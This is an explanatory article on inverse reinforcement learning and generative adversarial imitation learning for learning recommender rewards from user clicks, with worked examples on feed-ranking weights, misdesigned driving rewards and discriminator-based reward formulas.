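# Learning reward functions from user behaviour with generative adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

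## What does it mean to infer a reward from what users do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from recorded actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state and action together. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to collect as much reward as it can under a given reward function, usually one that a designer wrote. IRL instead looks for a reward function under which the recorded actions make sense. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach they call revealed preference, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) relates IRL to that tradition. In an online shop, the recorded actions are clicks and purchases, and the hope is to learn more from them about what shoppers want than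 a fixed rule, such as one point per click, can express.

### One shopper, three items

Suppose a shopper opens a page that offers items A, B and C, and clicks one. Reinforcement learning models this as a Markov decision process. The state is the information that affects what happens next, which here is the page on the screen. The actions are the three possible clicks. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, a click on A or C might end the visit, while a click on B leads to a page with a matching accessory with probability 0.8 and to an empty page with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so if last week's purchases also affect what happens next, the state has to include them.

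A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies one needs rewards. Let A be worth 1 to the shopper, B 0.5, C nothing, and the accessory 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, and the quantity to maximise is the expected discounted sum, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) define in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Written out step by step, it is

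$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

With γ = 0.9, clicking B brings 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.22 and clicking A brings 1, so the best policy is to click B, even though A is the more rewarding item. With γ = 0.5, clicking B brings only 0.9, so clicking A is better. The best action therefore depends on the rewards, on where each action leads and on how much γ discounts later rewards.

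The shopper is the agent in this example. Many recommender systems instead treat the recommending program as the agent and the shopper as part of its environment.

### The same problem with the rewards missing

An observer who doesn't know the rewards has to infer them from the pages, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a record in which the shopper clicked B on every visit.

Stuart Russell posed this question in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. The basic difficulty of the field is that this set is usually large. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that even perfect information about optimal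 behaviour does not determine the reward.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes several reasons why different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A constant reward fits any behaviour. If A, B, C and the accessory are all worth zero, clicking B every time is as good as anything else. Rescaling the rewards also makes no difference, since B still ranks first if every reward is doubled. Finally, two rewards can differ by more than scale and still rank B first. In the numbers above, B came first because of the page it led to, but an observer who gave B a reward of 1 and everything else zero would predict the same clicks.

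Some of this ambiguity is harmless. As Gleave and Toyer point out, a difference of scale never changes the best policy. Other differences do change it, though perhaps only in states that never came up in the record. For example, we can't tell from a thousand clicks on B whether the shopper would want A or C if B sold out. Two reward functions that agreed until then may now recommend different items.

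How closely the inferred reward needs to match a user's true preferences depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate note that when IRL is used only to imitate someone, the inferred preferences need not be the true ones as long as they help with the imitation. They do need to be true when the aim is to find out what a person wants. A recommender that copies past behaviour on familiar pages is a case of imitation, while one that has to handle new stock is closer to needing the true preferences.

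More varied evidence from the demonstrator, meaning whoever produced the recorded actions, can shrink the set. Papers often call the demonstrator an "expert", even when it is an ordinary shopper. Cao and colleagues proved that, for demonstrators who choose partly at random in the way described below, observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead combine several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, they assume a limit on how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, keep only the rewards under which it stays within that limit, and intersect the resulting sets. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. The constant reward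 always remains, because all behaviour is equally good under it, so Kim and colleagues need a further rule to exclude it.

### How maximum entropy narrows the choice

Before anyone had a good way to pick one reward, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitation doesn't require picking one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. For the shopper, the features might be low price and fast delivery. They then computed the average discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator collects. If a learned policy collects nearly the same totals, it earns nearly the same total reward whatever the true weights are, as long as their size is bounded. Their algorithm finds weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats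 until the demonstrator's advantage is small. The final policy performs about as well as the demonstrator under the unknown true reward, but the learned weights may be wrong.

That guarantee left a gap. As Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected, many different policies can match the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing among them. Their own proposal was to take, out of all the probability distributions over behaviour that match the demonstrator's totals, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as undecided as possible. The result has a simple form. For a single choice with no later consequences it is

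$$P(a)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}}$$

where *a* is A, B or C. Equal rewards mean equal probabilities, and a better action becomes exponentially more likely as its advantage grows: one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7.

Suppose that over 100 visits the shopper clicks B 60 times, A 30 times and C 10 times. If we set C's reward to zero, the formula gives A a reward of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and B a reward of ln 6 ≈ 1.79. The constant reward no longer fits, since it predicts a third of the clicks for each item. Scale now matters too, because doubling the rewards would change the predicted shares to roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent. The clicks still don't determine an additive constant, since raising all three rewards by 5 leaves the predicted shares the same.

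All of this extra precision comes from assuming that users click on A or C only in random lapses, which happen less often the worse the item is. Skalse and Abate call such an assumption a behavioural model. They argue that every IRL method needs one, and that no simple model can fully capture how human behaviour relates to human preferences. In the one-page example, the inferred reward is just the logarithm of the click count, so B gets the highest reward even if it got its 60 clicks by being at the top of the page. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that fitting by likelihood tends to assign high reward to frequent actions, including ones that do not reflect optimal behaviour.

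The method is more useful when items share features, because a click on one item then also gives information about the others. Fitting starts with some weights and repeatedly corrects them. Each round computes how much of each feature the model predicts the demonstrator will collect, compares that with the record, and raises the weight of any feature the model undercounts. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Given the start and end of a trip from the test set, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's real one. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 percent, and the best competing IRL method gave 77.7 percent. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning a reward at all, and only about one point came from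 the maximum-entropy form.

Once actions have consequences, some of the old ambiguity returns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates an exact description of it. Choose any value ν for each state at each time step, with zero at the end; there is then exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy π together with those values:

$$r_t(s,a)=\log \pi_t(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]+\nu_t(s)$$

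With γ at 0.9 again, B's own reward depends on the value of the accessory page behind it. If that page has a value of zero, B's own reward is 1.79, as before. If it has a value of 1, the page accounts for 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of B's appeal, and B's own reward is only 1.07, slightly less than A's 1.10. Both accounts predict 60, 30 and 10 clicks, but their predictions differ once the shop removes the accessory page. Shifting reward between an action and what follows it in this way is an instance of reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged in the original environment.

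Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising entropy over whole sequences of states and actions also rewards uncertainty in the environment, which biases the model towards actions with unpredictable and possibly risky results. Maximum causal entropy, the later form of the method, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

### Learning a distribution from samples

The denominator of the maximum-entropy formula is hard to compute for whole visits. For three items it is a sum of three terms, but for a visit it is a sum over every possible sequence of pages and clicks, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the visit. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing the sequences by using a recursive calculation, which worked because they had a complete map of the roads. A shop with millions of items and unknown transition probabilities has no equivalent map, so later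 methods borrowed a technique that needs only samples.

That technique is the generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, originally to produce data such as images. It consists of two neural networks with opposed training goals. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, for instance pictures of shoes. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and artificial pictures and estimates the probability $D(x)$ that each picture $x$ is real. Training pushes the discriminator towards high outputs on real pictures and low outputs on artificial ones, and pushes the generator towards pictures that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. The discriminator maximises $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1-D(x))]$, and the generator minimises it. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator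 outputs $p_{\text{real}}(x)/(p_{\text{real}}(x)+p_{\text{generated}}(x))$, which is one half everywhere if the two distributions coincide. Training does not require a formula for the distribution of real pictures. In practice, it can oscillate or settle on a generator that produces only a few kinds of picture. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) later applied the same adversarial training to actions.

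### Why not copy the clicks, or just ask?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler approach that skips the reward and trains a classifier on the same records to predict the click from the page. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents both cloning and IRL as approaches to imitation learning, but cloning learns a policy directly while IRL learns a reward function. Cloning needs no model of the shop and no trial runs, and it may be enough for a shopper who sees the same page every day.

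The known weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound. A clone that makes a wrong click reaches a page the real shopper seldom visited, where it has little data and is more likely to err again. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite the standard result that, with an error rate of ε on the demonstrator's own states, the bound on the expected number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε. With a 1 percent error rate and 20 clicks, that term is 4. If the learner can practise in the environment and ask the demonstrator for the right action wherever it ends up, the term falls to Tε, or 0.2. These are worst cases, and Sun and van der Schaar attribute the improvement to practice in the environment. GAIL-style imitation also includes such practice, so the improvement can't be credited to a learned reward.

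The reason to learn a reward function, rather than just copy behaviour, is that the reward may carry over to new situations. Abbeel and Ng wrote that reinforcement learning is founded on the presupposition that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If B sells out, a model trained to copy clicks on B has no basis for choosing between A and C, whereas a reward function still ranks them. But that ranking is only useful if the data constrained it, and the clicks of a shopper who always chose B don't show whether they prefer A or C.

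One could also ask the shopper. In preference learning a person sees two options and says which is better, and the usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability of preferring B to A as

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with two items in place of three. With the rewards inferred from the 100 visits, it predicts that the shopper will name B two times out of three. Chatbot developers learn rewards from such comparisons on a large scale, and Sun and van der Schaar count that as a form of IRL. Here the term has a narrower sense, inferring rewards from actions that people took for their own reasons. Asking the shopper to choose between A and C can show which of the two they prefer, which can't be learned from a record full of clicks on B. Gleave and Toyer credit preference queries with avoiding this ambiguity of demonstrations,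 but the queries require more mental effort from the user. Clicks take no extra effort from the shopper, and a shop already has millions of them.

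## What goes wrong when a reward is written by hand?

A hand-written reward is usually a weighted sum. The designer chooses some quantities to measure, gives each a weight, and adds up the results:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,f_i(s,a)$$

In a shop, the quantities $f_i$ might be clicks and purchases, which may be poor stand-ins for what the designer wants. The weights $w_i$ may be wrong even if the quantities are right. A weighted sum that works on one task may fail on another, and it stays the same when the users or the stock change.

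### A feed formula with numbers in it

Twitter published the weights of its feed-ranking formula in March 2023. No major platform had done so before, Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company, now called X, released a much fuller version of its code in August 2026, again with the weights. A trained model predicts about sixty things that a particular viewer might do with a post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the new code. The formula multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

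$$\text{score}=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid\text{viewer, post})$$

If X gave a program $w_a$ points whenever the viewer took action $a$, this would be the expected immediate reward for showing the post. X uses the number to sort posts, with some adjustments afterwards, rather than to train a policy. Social Media Today's list of the weights includes 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report.

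Suppose a viewer follows two accounts. One has posted a recipe and the other a political insult, and the model makes the following (invented) predictions.

| Action | Weight | Recipe: probability | Recipe: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 1% | 0.200 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
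| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | | **0.350** | | **0.303** |

The recipe ranks first. If we change only the reply weight, back to its 2023 value of 13.5, and keep the viewer and the posts the same, the recipe scores 0.435 and the insult scores 0.813. A reply weight of 6 is enough to put the insult first.

### Angry replies and backward hopping

A reward of one point per click gives a click on a misleading headline the same score as a click on an honest one. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) lists misleading headlines under quality, which it separates from predicted engagement, the main basis for ranking on most platforms. A click is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designer cares about.

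Replies on X are a well-documented case. Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied 715 American users in September and October 2024 (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). The participants answered a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded both the feed X selected for them and the feed from accounts they followed. X's selection tended to amplify posts that clashed with the user's stated values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but they were where users engaged most with posts they disagreed with. The study was observational, so it can't show by itself that the replies caused the pattern. However, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more such posts.

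*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined a benchmark that rewards a simulated humanoid for walking or crawling. The researchers wrote two simple control scripts, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward as the best learned policies. Reweighting the terms of such a reward may not help if none of them measures what people mean by walking.

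### What should a crash cost?

A reward can measure the right things but weight them badly. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained driving programs by reinforcement learning, and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that never leaves its parking space. In seven of those nine, the car that crashes scored higher.

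Designers can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a full trip earns 100 points for progress and a crash costs 20. The car that crashes halfway gets 50 − 20 = 30 points, and the parked car gets nothing. Raising the penalty to 100 brings the crashed car's total down to −50, below the parked car's. But a car that finishes one trip in three and crashes halfway on the other two still averages zero, the same as the parked car. Driving therefore scores higher than parking for any car that crashes less often than that. For parking to score higher whenever a car crashes more than once in 1,000 trips, the penalty has to be about 100,000 points, a number few designers would guess.

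Knox and colleagues used this kind of calculation to find how often a car could crash before parking scored higher than driving under each published reward. For all nine rewards, that crash rate was higher than their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers, and for the strictest it was about 2,000 times as high. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which they didn't think should meet real-world standards.) Designers have a practical reason to keep penalties mild, because a program that loses 100,000 points per crash early in training may learn never to move. But a penalty that helps a program learn may not reflect how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value during training.

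Weights that look sensible individually can also reward the wrong behaviour when a program adds them up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts design rewards in a controlled study. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, but the learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time. For example, a shop's recommender might earn 1 point for each click and 5 for each purchase. A visit with two clicks and a purchase then earns 7 points, while a visit with ten clicks and no purchase earns 10, so the recommender scores higher by keeping the shopper browsing.

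### Terms that only suit one task

Of the 19 driving papers, 13 included terms that rewarded a way of driving rather than its result, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Designers often add such terms to speed up learning. A penalty for changing lanes may do no harm on an empty road, but it penalises the safest response when a pedestrian near the car behaves unpredictably and the car should move over. One team that trained a racing program acknowledged that its cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

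Reward shaping in the strict sense, which leaves the best policy unchanged, avoids this problem. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the papers with such terms, and none discussed whether its terms had this property.

Designers can also overfit a reward to the learning algorithm. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had written a linear reward, trained a program on it, and changed the weights or terms until they liked the result. This procedure tests the reward with only one algorithm, length of training, and setting. Booth and colleagues found evidence of such overfitting in their study of experts. Wider testing is slow in some fields. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025) reports that testing a single reward function in simulations of the human body takes 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation.

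### A fixed formula and a changing audience

Some reward weights go out of date. Fuel prices change often, for example, and Knox and colleagues point out that a car's reward would need a new weight for fuel consumption each time.

X's weights similarly depend on its users' habits. Twitter first set the weights so that each term contributed about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve its platform metrics, according to its 2023 documentation, which the *Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) points to a comment in the 2026 code, which says that the weights reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. That is one reason why copying a link has such a large weight. If the average probability of copying a link rose from 0.5 to 2 percent, perhaps because a new button made it easier, the term's average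 contribution would rise from 0.1 to 0.4 points, even though the copied links might well mean less than before.

When users' behaviour changes, X can update its predictions by retraining the model, but someone has to change the weights by hand. Narayanan reported that Twitter stored the weights separately from the rest of its code because it needed to adjust them so often. A shop has the same problem when it adds new stock, because a bonus for cheap items that worked for phone cases may be a poor guide to what people want in a laptop.

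### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can now do the trial and error for the designer. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, the model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the code based on the results. These rewards usually work far better than the ones people write. The search matters a great deal because the rewards a model writes can vary widely in quality. In one recorded round, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the initial checks, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89 percent of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

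The researchers also tested 30 choices in how to run such a search, such as how much history to show the language model, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped. Intuitions about how to improve a reward evidently don't transfer well between tasks, even when they concern how to search for the reward rather than the reward itself.

Automation helps a lot with the weights but rather little with the proxies, because the system still needs some way to identify the best policy. On the humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, yet human raters judged all nine unnatural, though there were only two raters and both had co-written the paper. Another policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause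 severe pain.

Another approach is to check a reward against human judgment before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a metric meant to help designers choose a reward that satisfies another person's preferences. Eleven practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions under three conditions, one of which showed them only the functions. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), had 11 practitioners set the reward weights from scratch, with or without the metric. The follow-up excluded language-model tools because most need too much training time for an interactive study.

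### Why people still write rewards by hand

The best argument for a written formula is that people can find its mistakes. Once Knox and colleagues had the full formulas, they needed only some arithmetic to find that seven driving rewards favoured a crash. Getting the formulas was harder, because only one of the ten papers described its reward and training set-up thoroughly, and the researchers had to write to the other nine teams. X has published its weights, so outsiders can check them directly and correct one another. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. In the code, the weights multiply probabilities predicted for one viewer, not counts of past reports and likes. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by an expert group, makes a similar case for openness and asks for platforms' weights to be made public.

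A written formula is also quick to repair. In July 2026, X added 15 to the reply weight for original posts by the viewer's mutual follows, raising it from 5 to 20. If the recipe in the table came from a mutual follow, its score would rise from 0.35 to 0.50, while the insult's would stay at 0.303. Bier called the change a "15x boost", though it is a fourfold increase, and said it had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. X has published no measurement to support that figure, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) says the reporter's own feed suggested otherwise. Still, anyone can read what X changed, and X could easily undo it.

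X's formula is short and readable, but it uses predictions from a large model that nobody can read in the same way. Narayanan noted in 2023 that Twitter had not released the trained models behind the predictions, for privacy reasons, so its code could not explain why a given user saw a given post.

### The choices that learning leaves to the designer

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the guessed weights with weights fitted to recorded actions, but the designer still has to decide what the reward can depend on. Knox and colleagues observe that many of the older methods learn only the weights of features that someone has already chosen. If a shop's features include price but not delivery time, these methods cannot learn that shoppers care about delivery, however much data they have. A neural network can build its own features from raw data, which may avoid this problem, but then there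 is no list of weights to inspect. Knox and colleagues add that there is no apparent way to grade a learned reward without already knowing the true one. One can still partly check the network with their own tests, by giving it two histories that everyone would rank the same way, such as the crash and the parked car, and comparing the totals.

Someone also has to decide whose behaviour deserves copying, which is a judgment much like giving a reply a weight of 5. A reward fitted to what X's users did in 2024 would be fitted to their angry replies too, and a method that assumes people mostly choose what they like would give high scores to the posts that provoked those replies. Using the actions of satisfied long-term customers, or of paid experts, would give a different reward.

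In the adversarial methods, the designer must also build the discriminator, the classifier that estimates whether an action came from the demonstrator or from the policy. Its inputs determine what the policy is rewarded for. If they include the time of day, a recommender may lose reward for making a good suggestion at an hour when the demonstrator was usually asleep. If they leave out the price, the policy can recommend items that cost ten times as much as anything the demonstrator bought, and the discriminator cannot directly detect the difference.

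## How does a discriminator turn observed actions into a reward?

A discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, and a formula converts that probability into a reward for the policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced this approach, known as GAIL, and derived it from inverse reinforcement learning. The derivation explains why the reward works during training and why it disappears once training succeeds.

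This example again uses a page with three items, but the shopper, who is the demonstrator, now clicks A on 70 percent of visits, B on 20 percent and C on 10 percent. Each visit ends after one click. The policy starts by choosing each item a third of the time. All logarithms are natural.

### A contest between rewards and policies

Ho and Ermon write their formulas in terms of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Put back into rewards, their starting point is maximum causal entropy IRL:

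$$\max_r\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[r]-\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big)\Big)$$

The expectations are discounted totals, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. The inner maximum is the best score any policy could reach under the reward r, including a bonus for randomness. The outer maximum selects the reward under which the demonstrator comes closest to that score.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives a closed form for the inner maximum, which for a single click is the logarithm of $e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}+e^{r(C)}$. If every item has a reward of zero, the whole expression equals −log 3, or −1.099. Its highest value is −0.802, reached when the rewards are log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1, plus any shared constant. So the solution to this version of the problem is an informative reward.

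Finding the reward takes a lot of computation. For every candidate reward, the search has to solve the inner maximization again, which in a real shop is a complete reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon wanted to learn the policy directly.

### From rewards to visits

They did so by describing each policy by the states it visits and what it does there. The occupancy measure ρ adds up, over all time steps, the chance of being in state *s* and choosing action *a*, with later steps discounted:

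$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

Suppose for a moment that B leads to an accessory page with probability 0.8 and that γ is 0.9. If the shopper clicks B on 20 percent of visits, B has an occupancy of 0.2 and the accessory page has one of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144. In the one-click example, an item's occupancy is just its share of the clicks. (Over an endless visit the values sum to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution.)

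A policy's expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s,a) × r(s,a) over all pairs, and each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. The problem therefore becomes

$$\max_r\min_\pi\ \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\text{user}}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)-H(\pi)$$

Ho and Ermon proved that the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped, so one can fix the policy first and then look for the reward that gives the demonstrator the biggest lead over it. Suppose the policy picks each of three options a third of the time, while the demonstrator picks A 70% of the time. A reward of 1,000 for A then gives the demonstrator a lead of (0.7 − 0.333) × 1,000, or about 367, and a reward of a million gives a thousand times as much. Because the reward can grow without limit, only a policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy exactly avoids an unlimited loss. In optimisation terms, IRL is the dual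 of a matching problem, and the rewards are the dual variables, which penalise each mismatch.

But exact matching is a bad target when data are limited. A shop with millions of items has recorded clicks on only some of them, and a policy that matched those records exactly would never choose the rest. Ho and Ermon relaxed the target by subtracting a penalty that depends on the reward, and different penalties give different algorithms. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship method, for instance, corresponds to no penalty on rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features with bounded weights, and an infinite penalty on every other reward. This restriction can hurt performance. On a simulated four-legged robot, a scaled-up version of the method did worse than choosing actions at random.

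### The penalty that produces a classifier

GAIL's penalty allows any positive reward. It is the average, over the demonstrator's actions, of

$$g(r)=r-\log(1-e^{-r})$$

Subtracting this from the demonstrator's lead cancels the *r* that the demonstrator earns and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\big[\log(1-e^{-r})\big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$$

Now write D for 1 − e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1 whenever r is positive. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the expression turns into

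$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[\log D]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D)]$$

Finding the best reward under GAIL's penalty is the same task as training the discriminator in a generative adversarial network with the logistic loss. This is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and it equals −log D for an action of the demonstrator's and −log(1 − D) for one of the policy's. The penalty also keeps rewards from growing without limit. As the reward r increases, the demonstrator's term, log(1 − e^(−r)), never rises above zero, while the policy's term keeps getting worse. Ho and Ermon showed that any strictly decreasing convex classification loss has a corresponding penalty.

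### The best discriminator and the distance it measures

With the policy held fixed, setting the derivative of $p_{\text{user}}\log D+p_{\text{policy}}\log(1-D)$ to zero for each item gives the same best D as for pictures:

$$D=\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{p_{\text{user}}+p_{\text{policy}}}$$

For A this is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.333) = 0.677. For B it is 0.375 and for C 0.231.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out what the objective equals when D is at its best:

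$$-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{user}},p_{\text{policy}})$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is defined using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p. If m is the average of p_user and p_policy, JS is half of KL(p_user‖m) plus half of KL(p_policy‖m). It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to log 2 ≈ 0.693, when they don't overlap. In the example, the objective is −1.237, which is −1.386 + 0.150. The 0.150 is twice JS, so JS is 0.075.

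The constants are easy to get wrong, because Ho and Ermon leave out the two halves in their definition. Their D_JS is therefore twice as large, 0.150 here. GAIL's full goal is to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\text{user}})-\lambda H(\pi)$$

where λ sets how much randomness is worth. The −log 4 has no effect on training, but the factor of two changes what a given λ means.

GAIL trains the policy without computing this divergence. In each round, it runs the policy, updates the discriminator with one gradient step on both the policy's and the demonstrator's actions, and then updates the policy with one reinforcement learning step using the discriminator's reward. An image generator doesn't need such a reward, because we can calculate how each pixel affects D and use that to update the generator directly. But a click's effect on later pages depends on how the shop and the shopper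 respond, and nobody has a formula for that, so the policy has to learn by trial and error.

Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks, using programs trained on a known reward function as demonstrators. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, GAIL scored 4,516 with four demonstrations of about 50 steps each, while the demonstrator scored 4,463 and behavioural cloning scored −494. Besides those 200 or so recorded steps, GAIL used 25 million steps of practice, and a shop without a simulator could hardly get that many from its customers. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

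### Three ways to pay the policy

The derivation gives −log(1 − D) as the reward. Two other common formulas are log D and its sum with the first, log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) is p_user/p_policy, this sum equals the log ratio, log(p_user/p_policy).

| Item | D | log D | −log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.677 | −0.389 | 1.131 | 0.742 |
| B | 0.375 | −0.981 | 0.470 | −0.511 |
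| C | 0.231 | −1.466 | 0.262 | −1.204 |

The rewards −log(1 − D), log D and the log ratio all rank the items in the same order, but the gaps between rewards differ. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain that −log(1 − D) mainly rewards the policy for actions it underuses and barely distinguishes among those it overuses. log D mainly penalises the policy for actions it overuses and barely distinguishes among those it underuses, while the log ratio treats both cases alike.

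The flat part of −log(1 − D) matters early in training, when a policy does many things that the demonstrator hardly ever does. Suppose the policy picks each of two items a third of the time, while the shopper picks one on 1 percent of visits and the other on 0.1 percent. Their rewards are 0.030 and 0.003 under −log(1 − D), which is almost no difference, but −3.5 and −5.8 under log D. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator on log D because they found the same flatness when generating images.

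The formulas also correspond to different divergences between the policy and the user. In the example, the policy's average log-ratio reward is −0.324, the negative of the KL divergence from the policy to the user. Maximising this reward therefore reduces that KL divergence rather than the Jensen-Shannon divergence, though both reach zero only when the policy matches the user perfectly. The choice of formula can also affect how long the policy's visits last, because log D is always negative and −log(1 − D) is always positive.

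Researchers haven't established from theory which formula is best. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose new ones, trained a policy with each on a simple video game, and kept the formulas whose policies behaved most like the demonstrator. The best formula then outperformed all the standard ones on games and robot tasks that weren't used in the search, although training with it isn't guaranteed to converge.

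Papers also differ on which reward they call GAIL's and on whether a high D indicates the policy or the demonstrator. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) lists log D as GAIL's reward, while Chirra and colleagues list −log(1 − D). In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is high for the policy and log D is a cost. This account uses the opposite convention, with D high for the demonstrator, so their formula becomes the reward −log(1 − D).

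That difference matters in two papers that apply GAIL to user behaviour. *Generative Inverse Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Recommendation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2020) uses it to build a recommender called InvRec, and *Generative Adversarial Reward Learning for Generalized Behavior Tendency Inference* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to traffic signals and gaze. Both papers combine Ho and Ermon's loss, which makes D high for the policy, with a reward that rises with D. The reward is log D in the first paper and log D − log(1 − D) in the second. Taken literally, the second paper's formulas give A, B and C rewards of −0.742, 0.511 and 1.204 in the example, so training would push the policy towards the item the shopper likes least. The code behind the experiments presumably used matching signs.

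### One update, and then the end

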